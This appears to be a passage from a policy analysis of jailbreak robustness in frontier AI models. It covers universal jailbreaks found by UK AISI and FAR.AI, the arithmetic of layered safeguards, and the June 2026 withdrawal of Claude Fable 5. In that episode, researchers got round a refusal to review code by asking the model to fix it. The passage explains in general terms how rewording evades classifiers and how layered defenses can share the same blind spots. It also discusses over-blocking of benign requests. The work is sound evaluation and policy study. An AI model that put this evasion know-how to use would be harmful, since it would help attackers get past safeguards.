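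UK AISI has continued to break safeguards as defenses have grown stronger. In 2026, its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model was carrying out long tasks as an agent. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, the experts needed six hours to find the jailbreak, and a configuration problem then kept them from checking OpenAI's repair.

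OpenAI searched much harder for weaknesses in the next model, GPT-5.6. In its system card, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the card by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added mitigations, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

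The GPT-5.6 result is better evidence for the induction from past jailbreaks to future ones than a long list of broken models. It suggests that fixing a system's known jailbreaks does not quickly leave testers with no new ones to find. It also gives little reason to think that the fortyfold increase in biology has carried over to cyber misuse, where the experts' work still took only hours.

### Image classifiers and public contests

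Defenses in image recognition suffered a similar series of defeats. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier misidentify a picture, and others soon began to publish defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on the same flawed idea, and they defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen more, although their inventors had tried to test them against attackers who knew how they worked.

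This history is a good reason to distrust a developer's claim to have tested its own defense thoroughly, but it is weaker evidence about whether attackers will defeat a commercial chatbot. Researchers attacking image classifiers usually had a complete copy of the classifier and could experiment on it in private for as long as they liked. Someone attacking a hosted model sees only its replies, and the developer can monitor the attempts, quickly change the defense or close the account.

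Anthropic has run contests under conditions closer to these. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype of the company's safety classifiers. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody did, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

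Anthropic's prototype had held, but it was too strict to sell. In February 2025 the company opened a more practical version to the public for about a week, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of attempts. Participants broke this version within days, and four people cleared all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

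The next generation of classifiers, which Anthropic announced in January 2026, did better. The company reported that red-teamers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

Hours spent in these contests aren't directly comparable with hours in UK AISI's results, because an hour of testing by a specialist is a much stronger test than an hour by a curious volunteer. Readers can't learn much from a claim of "thousands of hours of red-teaming" in a launch post unless they also know who did the work. Government testers also found universal jailbreaks while testing several versions of the same family of classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, and Anthropic changed the design in response.

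### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Most of these tests covered a single company's models, and UK AISI withheld the names in its comparisons. In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that compares named models from four companies under the same attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the design.

They started with 67 building blocks, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team then ran the attacks through the paid interface that any software developer can use.

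The targets were 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half included an explicit harmful purpose.

Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the team used three stages:

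1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in the same domain and again had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain.

An attack counted as universal for a model if it succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 of the 72, in at least one domain. Three automated graders had to agree on each success. They checked whether the answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful content that a full answer would include.

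| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

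More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, and nearly half were against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the 448 universal jailbreaks share building blocks, so they do not represent 448 separate flaws, though an attacker needs only one jailbreak. The team also tested the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks for either.

The team calculated the lower two costs by dividing its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. In a second estimate, Timm and colleagues modeled an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak for a single domain. Outside biology, that attacker would pay between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

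The $14,200 figure, by contrast, is a statistical lower bound for models that the team failed to break, and it applies only to attackers who search in the same way. It is the same for every model and domain in which the team found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it reflects the size of the search. It cannot show whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, or by how much either exceeds the bound.

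Biology is the exception, because the team found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is misleading on this point. It says $58 buys an attack on Grok 4.5 that works "across every domain we tested", but in the paper $58 is the average cost of an attack that works in at least one domain.

Grading errors may also partly explain the zeros in biology, so the finding of "no universal jailbreak in biology" is less certain than it looks. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked 600 responses by hand and found that the automated graders had missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. If the graders missed a third of all successes, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. Grading errors cannot be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's attacks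 did pass the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3, the previous version.

The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are more reliable. The staff read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are closely related to the models in the table, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second review. The graders wrongly marked only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so grading errors don't explain the hundreds of successes against Grok and Gemini.

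FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct or would make an attacker more capable. Its attacks consisted of one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and the ranking could change with longer conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, found that models ranked differently in single-message tests than in longer conversations.

### Why one tester found nothing where another succeeded

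UK AISI broke the safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are compatible, and the difference between them shows that finding no universal jailbreak means little without a description of the attacks tried.

Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target model's responses. Such attacks take more resources but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. FAR.AI's version of a minimum standard covers widely available attacks that take few resources, so passing it shows that a model can stop those. UK AISI's specialists could invent new attacks, and the biology jailbreak that took seven hours shows that they sometimes had to.

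FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had mitigated the attacks that UK AISI reported before the launch. Those mitigations may also have stopped some of FAR.AI's attacks. The published results don't show how much of the difference comes from the mitigations and how much from the attackers' skill.

FAR.AI's zeros are therefore not counterexamples to the inductive argument. A stronger tester had already broken two of the four models that survived its test, counting older versions. The leaderboard does refute a simpler version of the argument, that all models are about equally easy to break. Under identical attacks, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak was more than 200 times higher for the two strongest models than for the weakest.

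### Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The evidence is much better for Fable 5 than for the other two.

Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. In a statement on access to the model, Anthropic wrote that none of these testers had yet found a universal jailbreak. If that is right, Fable 5 was at least a temporary exception to UK AISI's unbroken record. But Anthropic was describing its own product and applying its own definition of "universal". FAR.AI's test in July provides an outside check, but only for the simpler kind of attack.

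People have found narrower ways around the safeguards. Anthropic confirmed that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Another researcher's claim, made within days of the launch, looks weaker. Anthropic disputed it and, Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek, found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available in public sources.

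A lack of public reports is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Anthropic runs a program on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review, and someone who finds a serious one has a good reason to tell Anthropic first.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on August 7, Anthropic said it had introduced a new classifier because the old one stopped too many ordinary questions, such as those about symptoms or lab results. It did not mention a jailbreak as a cause. In the company's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

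The change still matters to this record because FAR.AI had tested the stricter version three weeks earlier. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests. That check tests whether the classifier draws the line in the right place, but a determined attacker might still find gaps that the old safety margin happened to cover, and the 2025 public contest showed how much can depend on that margin.

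Anthropic changed what its cyber safeguards block again with Fable 5.1, released in September. The new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because Anthropic now lets people use the model to discover vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained from Fable 5 might therefore not count as a jailbreak on Fable 5.1. A developer can lower the number of jailbreaks by permitting what it used to block, which is sometimes the right decision but doesn't make the safeguards more robust.

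OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol and cites internal and external testing, but does not mention universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reports in a separate post that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the gain to new training of the model itself, and its classifiers and monitoring might stop some of the requests that Astra did not refuse. The tests used attacks OpenAI already had, so the result is of little help in estimating how long a team like UK AISI's would need to find a new one.

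### How far the induction carries

If a team has broken 30 systems out of 30, Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate its chance of breaking the next one. The formula is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes and n the number of attempts, which gives 31/32, or about 97%. But the rule requires that every system have the same chance of being broken, and safeguards have changed too much for that. Breaking a 2023 model that relied on refusal training alone is poor evidence that the team can break one with several classifiers and more than a year of repairs.

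A more serious objection is that the testers have had help that outside attackers lack. UK AISI examined OpenAI's biological safeguards with what Burges Salmon calls deep, non-public access, including versions of the models trained to be helpful without refusing. OpenAI describes the work as a continuing collaboration that is not tied to any one launch. A developer also has no reason to ban testers it has invited, whereas an attacker who sends hundreds of suspicious requests may lose the account before finding anything. What took UK AISI seven hours could therefore take an outside attacker weeks, or the attacker might never succeed.

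The objection does not apply to every break, though. The ten-minute break used a technique that anyone could have found online. FAR.AI had only ordinary paid access when it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hundreds of times. Attackers also far outnumber government testers, have no deadline, and can share what works. An unskilled attacker may only have to copy a universal jailbreak that someone more skilled has found.

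Defenders can reply that developers usually fix a jailbreak once it is reported. Nearly all of UK AISI's record concerns versions of systems that developers have since changed, which was the purpose of the testing. The record supports the claim that skilled testers have kept finding new universal jailbreaks after the old ones were fixed, most clearly in the repeated breaks of GPT-5.6 before its launch. It does not establish that jailbreaks are "inevitable" in the stronger sense that the public can always find a working universal jailbreak for the current version. The danger also depends on whether a developer learns of a jailbreak and fixes it before an attacker has made much use of it. Tests in which the finder reports everything immediately cannot settle that question.

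The rising cost of attacks is the hardest part of the record to interpret, because both sides can cite it as evidence. People who think jailbreaks are inevitable can point out that attacks are still affordable. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, which wouldn't deter a criminal gang or a government. Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defenses improve, and thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it".

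Someone who thinks the problem is manageable can accept all of that and still say that safeguards only need to be too hard for most attackers to break, for long enough to be useful. UK AISI makes a version of this case. It expects dangerous capabilities to become cheaper and spread to models with poor safeguards, so it does not think safeguards will prevent all misuse. But strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the spread, giving governments and companies time to prepare, for example by strengthening other defenses.

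The two positions disagree more about which attackers matter than about the record. Raising the effort needed to break a safeguard from ten minutes with a public technique to seven hours of original expert work is a large gain if the main worry is a lone amateur and nobody publishes the result, but it is almost no gain against a well-funded state program.

Safeguards also vary between companies. An attacker who fails to jailbreak Anthropic's Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, where a universal jailbreak cost FAR.AI about $58. For any task that both models can do, the weaker safeguards largely determine how hard the attack is, so Anthropic's extra effort protects Anthropic more than it protects the public. That effort makes a real difference to public safety only for tasks that Fable 5 can do and more easily broken models cannot.

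## Layered safeguards and the June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A developer can accept that people will keep finding jailbreaks and still argue that its model is safe enough to release. A jailbreak does limited damage if it unlocks little, takes a great deal of work to find and stops working soon after someone starts using it. Anthropic built Fable 5's safeguards on this reasoning. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, 2026, Anthropic says it aimed to keep non-universal jailbreaks narrow, ensure that universal ones took a great deal of work to find, and catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring.

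According to this reply, people will find some jailbreaks, but serious harm need not follow. Its first public test came three days after Fable 5's launch, when the US government forced the model offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial.

### The arithmetic of layers

The basic argument for defense in depth is that several mediocre filters together can block as many attacks as one excellent filter. If a developer stacks three layers that each miss 10% of attacks, and the misses are independent, the probability that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

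Independence means that an attack that beats the first layer is no more likely than any other to beat the second. There is good reason to doubt this, because the attacks that get past the first layer tend to be the ones that look most harmless, and the next filter will often miss them for the same reason. If the first layer misses 10% of attacks, and the second and third each miss half of what reaches them, 2.5% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). That is 25 times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers were independent and each missed 10%.

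A developer who tested each layer separately would not notice the difference. The second and third layers could each still miss only 10% of all attacks if they missed a smaller share of the attacks the first layer already catches. Only testing all the layers together shows how often they miss the same attacks.

Attackers can also try again. If the developer bans an account after 20 attempts, an attacker with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt has about a 2% chance of getting through before the ban. At 2.5% per attempt, the chance is about 40%. Without a ban, a thousand attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of getting through, even at the 1 in 1,000 rate for independent layers. These figures assume the chance stays the same on every attempt, so they understate the risk from real attackers, who learn from failures. Filters that stop nearly everything therefore still need monitoring that cuts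 off repeated attempts.

Making safeguard layers independent improves protection but also raises the number of false positives. If any one of three layers can block a request, and each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, independent layers together block about 5.9% of harmless requests, while layers that all make the same mistakes block only 2%.

### What Anthropic put around Fable 5

Refusal training and classifiers both rely mainly on a request's text, so a request that reads like ordinary programming may pass both. Access rules and account monitoring rely on who is asking and what else they have asked, so they are less likely to fail on the same requests as the text-based safeguards. Anthropic's launch post gives no figure for how often Fable 5's layers miss the same attacks.

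The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's tests of offensive cyber tasks, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests.

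Other tests did involve evasion. In one, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task, and could rewind or start over whenever a safeguard stopped it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models, though most of the tasks were simple. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and found that the model complied with none of the harmful single-message requests. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window. This is the most worrying result in the launch post, given how often the institute's specialists have succeeded elsewhere.

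Anthropic also made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a threshold. If nearly all harmful requests score above 70, a threshold of 70 would stop them and block few harmless requests. But an attacker could get a request scoring 80 through by finding a wording that lowers its score by 20. With the threshold at 40, the reworded request would score 60 and the classifier would still block it. The same wording would get a request scoring 50 through, but that request was probably harmless. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 publicly reported up to June 30 was roughly of this last kind.

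The margin fails when the wording of a dangerous request lowers its classifier score by more than the margin. Ordinary phrasing could do this, because it gives the classifier nothing suspicious to score.

Anthropic says it passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 for the user's convenience, since an answer from Opus is better than an outright refusal. The fallback also limits what an attacker can gain from a request that the classifiers catch. According to the Anthropic system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks when its classifiers are working, but the same underlying model without them scores far higher on skills such as writing exploits.

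Notifying users of a fallback is fair to honest users, but it also lets attackers learn which wordings the classifier catches. With another safeguard, Anthropic had planned not to notify users when it made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. Willison describes a "huge outcry" over this policy, which Anthropic had disclosed only in the system card. The company apologized and made the safeguard visible.

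The last layer, monitoring, relies on the 30-day record of traffic, including requests sent through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic promises not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it on schedule in almost all cases. The company says it has lost goodwill with customers because of the policy. A pattern of misuse that takes longer than a month to emerge will be harder to find in these records.

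### The price in false positives

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This is an average over all users, and some, such as security teams, may trigger the cyber classifier far more often than others, such as novelists. Most of the people the safeguards interrupt are also likely to be harmless. For example, if 1 in every 1,000 sessions were a real attempt at misuse and the safeguards triggered in 50 of every 1,000, at least 49 of those 50 interrupted sessions would involve no attempt at misuse.

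In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn conceded that the safeguards might at first block some benign requests. She said the company wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could. Security professionals who later defended the model in an open letter recalled that its protections were "so aggressive as to be the source of humor" on launch day.

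According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a later model, Claude Opus 5, falls back on cyber requests less often than Fable 5 does. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. This reduces false positives because the second check can clear harmless requests that the probe flagged, but it can't catch harmful requests that the probe missed because it never sees them. Using two filters that can each block a request on their own would reduce misses instead.

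### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, along with its warning about universal jailbreaks. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government had not objected.

On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's role was awkward because it was both a major investor in Anthropic and a cloud provider that sold access to Anthropic's models. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) notes that it remained unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it first told Anthropic.

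The best public description of the report is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company and reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

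Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. A company source gave Axios a different account, saying that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models and cited a national security threat without further details.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In it, Lutnick forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

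The order relied on a new use of export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of goods, software or technical information. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

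On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 30, Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

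### Anthropic's case

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mainly argued that the finding was narrow, that weaker models could do the same thing, and that a government that withdrew models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic's early account was somewhat more reassuring than its later one. On June 12 it described a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. But the researchers had planted some of the flaws in new code, so the model could not have known them from its training data. The June 12 statement also left out the exploit code that Fable 5 had written, which Anthropic confirmed on June 30. The company's own four-band scheme includes exploit writing among the uses it means to block, so calling the whole episode routine defensive work is hard to justify.

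The comparison with other models supports Anthropic's case more strongly. Its staff found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models they tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker would not have needed the jailbreak to obtain those particular results.

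This does not show what the technique could have obtained. If every model can find the flaws in a piece of code, running Fable 5 on that code reveals nothing about flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" describes only what happened in the report. The same request might have worked on harder code, or the classifiers might have intervened as the work became more dangerous. Finding out would take a direct test, and neither of Anthropic's posts on the withdrawal describes one.

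Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and denies that there was any jailbreak. Defenders have to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she considers help with this the most valuable thing a model can do for security. But Fable 5 refused one request and granted another that led to much the same information, so the researchers did get around a safeguard, though she may be right about how safeguards should work.

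Other security experts took Anthropic's side without having read the report. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls, which nearly 150 people had signed by June 16. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," Stamos said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their experience of how defenders use such models is evidence, but Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert with first-hand knowledge of Amazon's findings, and Anthropic had chosen her.

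The letter is also in tension with Anthropic's marketing. In its launch post, the company said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. If that is true, withdrawing it took a valuable tool from defenders, but a serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards would also give attackers capabilities they could not get elsewhere.

Whether the government's standard would halt all releases depends on what the standard was. If any narrow jailbreak is a reason for withdrawal, Anthropic is right that it would, since nobody has shown a deployed safeguard that resists all of them. But an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Under that rule, a less capable model could stay on the market even with far weaker safeguards. The rule would apply only to the most capable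 models, though each developer's next release might be one of them. In late June, for example, OpenAI limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called the arrangement a short-term step.

### The government's case

The administration gave its reasons bit by bit, in letters, a post on X, congressional testimony and remarks by unnamed officials. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest account on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had reported a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. He said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to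 fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

A source familiar with the government's thinking made the same complaint more sharply to Axios, accusing Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and of dismissing the problem as isolated. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico as reporting that another participant called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

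The argument behind these complaints is reasonable. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so the public depended on the safeguards for protection from Mythos-level hacking. Amazon reported a way around them within about two days of the launch. Nobody could be sure in an afternoon how far the technique reached, and an attacker might have needed only a few days of access to find out. On this view, it was sensible to pause first and investigate afterwards. Techzine, which agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, says Anthropic had helped create the alarm through its own warnings about Mythos.

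The order fits this argument poorly. Lutnick restricted access by nationality, but a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. He also included Mythos 5, whose vetted users have no cyber safeguards to jailbreak. When he relaxed the controls on June 26, he began with Mythos 5 and kept the restrictions on Fable 5, the more heavily guarded model.

These choices make more sense if officials were worried about which foreigners had access. Lutnick's letter referred to the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The administration had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said it had learned that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos.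 *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the reason for the limits. The June withdrawal is therefore only a partial example of how a government responds to a jailbreak.

Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic and questioned whether objective national security concerns were driving the order. Outsiders cannot easily test that suspicion, but it would be easier to dismiss if the government had published its technical assessment.

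In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he acknowledged other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the rules did not require it. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce.

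CAISI's opinion is therefore especially useful evidence. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of what the government's experts concluded, so it deserves some caution. Strong safeguards can still have a narrow gap, so the supposed failure that led to the order may have been real. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers did not see that gap as a sign of general weakness.

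### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier, in consultation with the government, to block the behavior in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Because Anthropic trained the classifier to stop this technique, a high block rate is the minimum to expect. It gives little indication of how the classifier would handle a different wording with the same purpose.

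When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so for the examples in Amazon's report, the block might make little difference to the user. The new classifier is useful only if the same wording could have led Fable 5 to produce more dangerous work on harder code, a possibility that Anthropic's comparison left open.

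Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first claim was too strong if Anthropic's 99% figure is right. The second held up well, since Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it did not say how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense, and that most organizations in need of help will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also argued that the episode had put every US developer under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards. Anthropic moved some way toward her position with Fable 5.1, which permitted much of what it had trained the classifier to block in June.

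It isn't clear that the classifier persuaded the government. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols for releases, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that nobody explained how the company had resolved the jailbreak concerns. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to change the restrictions again if circumstances changed. A company that treats this as a precedent will involve the government early, which may be good policy, but still won't know how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government acts.

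### What the warning achieved

Three days after publishing its warning, Anthropic relied on it in the June 12 statement. The company wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, that universal ones would probably be found eventually, and that "we stated this clearly when we released Fable 5".

The launch post is less clear than that. Its warning is half a sentence in the passage on cybersecurity classifiers, where Anthropic wrote that nobody could completely prevent universal jailbreaks. Anthropic did not predict there that someone would find one, and the jailbreak Amazon had found was narrow rather than universal. At the top of the same post, Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". A careful reader could take "safe" to mean "safe enough, given that some jailbreaks will remain", but a busy official or customer would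 more likely remember the opening claim.

The warning had some value. It was true, and Anthropic published it before anyone outside had embarrassed the company. Together with the disclosure of UK AISI's progress, it gave readers a reason not to treat the lack of a known universal jailbreak as proof that none existed. Anthropic's June 12 statement was less informative on this point because it repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak but omitted UK AISI's progress.

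The warning was incomplete because Anthropic did not say in the launch post which kinds of jailbreak would lead it to patch the model, restrict access or withdraw it, or how quickly it would decide. When Amazon's report arrived, Anthropic and the government had to argue about this by telephone, with a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic later acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. After the shutdown, it began drafting a severity scale with other companies and opened a program for reporting jailbreaks.

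Anthropic's advance warning about jailbreaks is a good answer to the accusation that it hid the risk, but it doesn't justify releasing the model. If anything, a developer that expects jailbreaks has more to justify than one that is taken by surprise, because it chose to go ahead despite expecting them.

The critics can also point to Anthropic's timetable. Axios observed on launch day that in less than three months the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model to releasing a public version. Anthropic says it used the time to build stronger safeguards and that these were now good enough, but the warning does not support that claim.

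To defend the release, Anthropic has to show either that the jailbreaks people are likely to find will give attackers little help, or that it will stop attackers before they do much damage. It also has to show that the benefits to everyone else outweigh the remaining harm. The June episode offers some evidence that jailbreaks give attackers little help, because the one that caused a crisis produced nothing that weaker models could not produce, at least on the code Amazon used.

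It offers almost none for the second. Amazon's researchers reported their own technique, and neither of Anthropic's posts on the withdrawal says that monitoring had detected them using it. Nobody learned how long a hostile user with a better jailbreak could have worked before Anthropic closed the account. Since Anthropic concedes that it cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, much of the case for releasing the model depends on how short that time is, which has not been measured.

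The administration objected mainly to how Anthropic reacted to the report, which no warning before the launch could have addressed. A company that expects jailbreaks should be ready to show a worried government, within hours, how much a new jailbreak lets users do. Anthropic's judgment that this one was minor looks right on the public evidence, but on June 12 it had little to offer officials beyond its own word and that of a reviewer it had chosen.

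## Scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is

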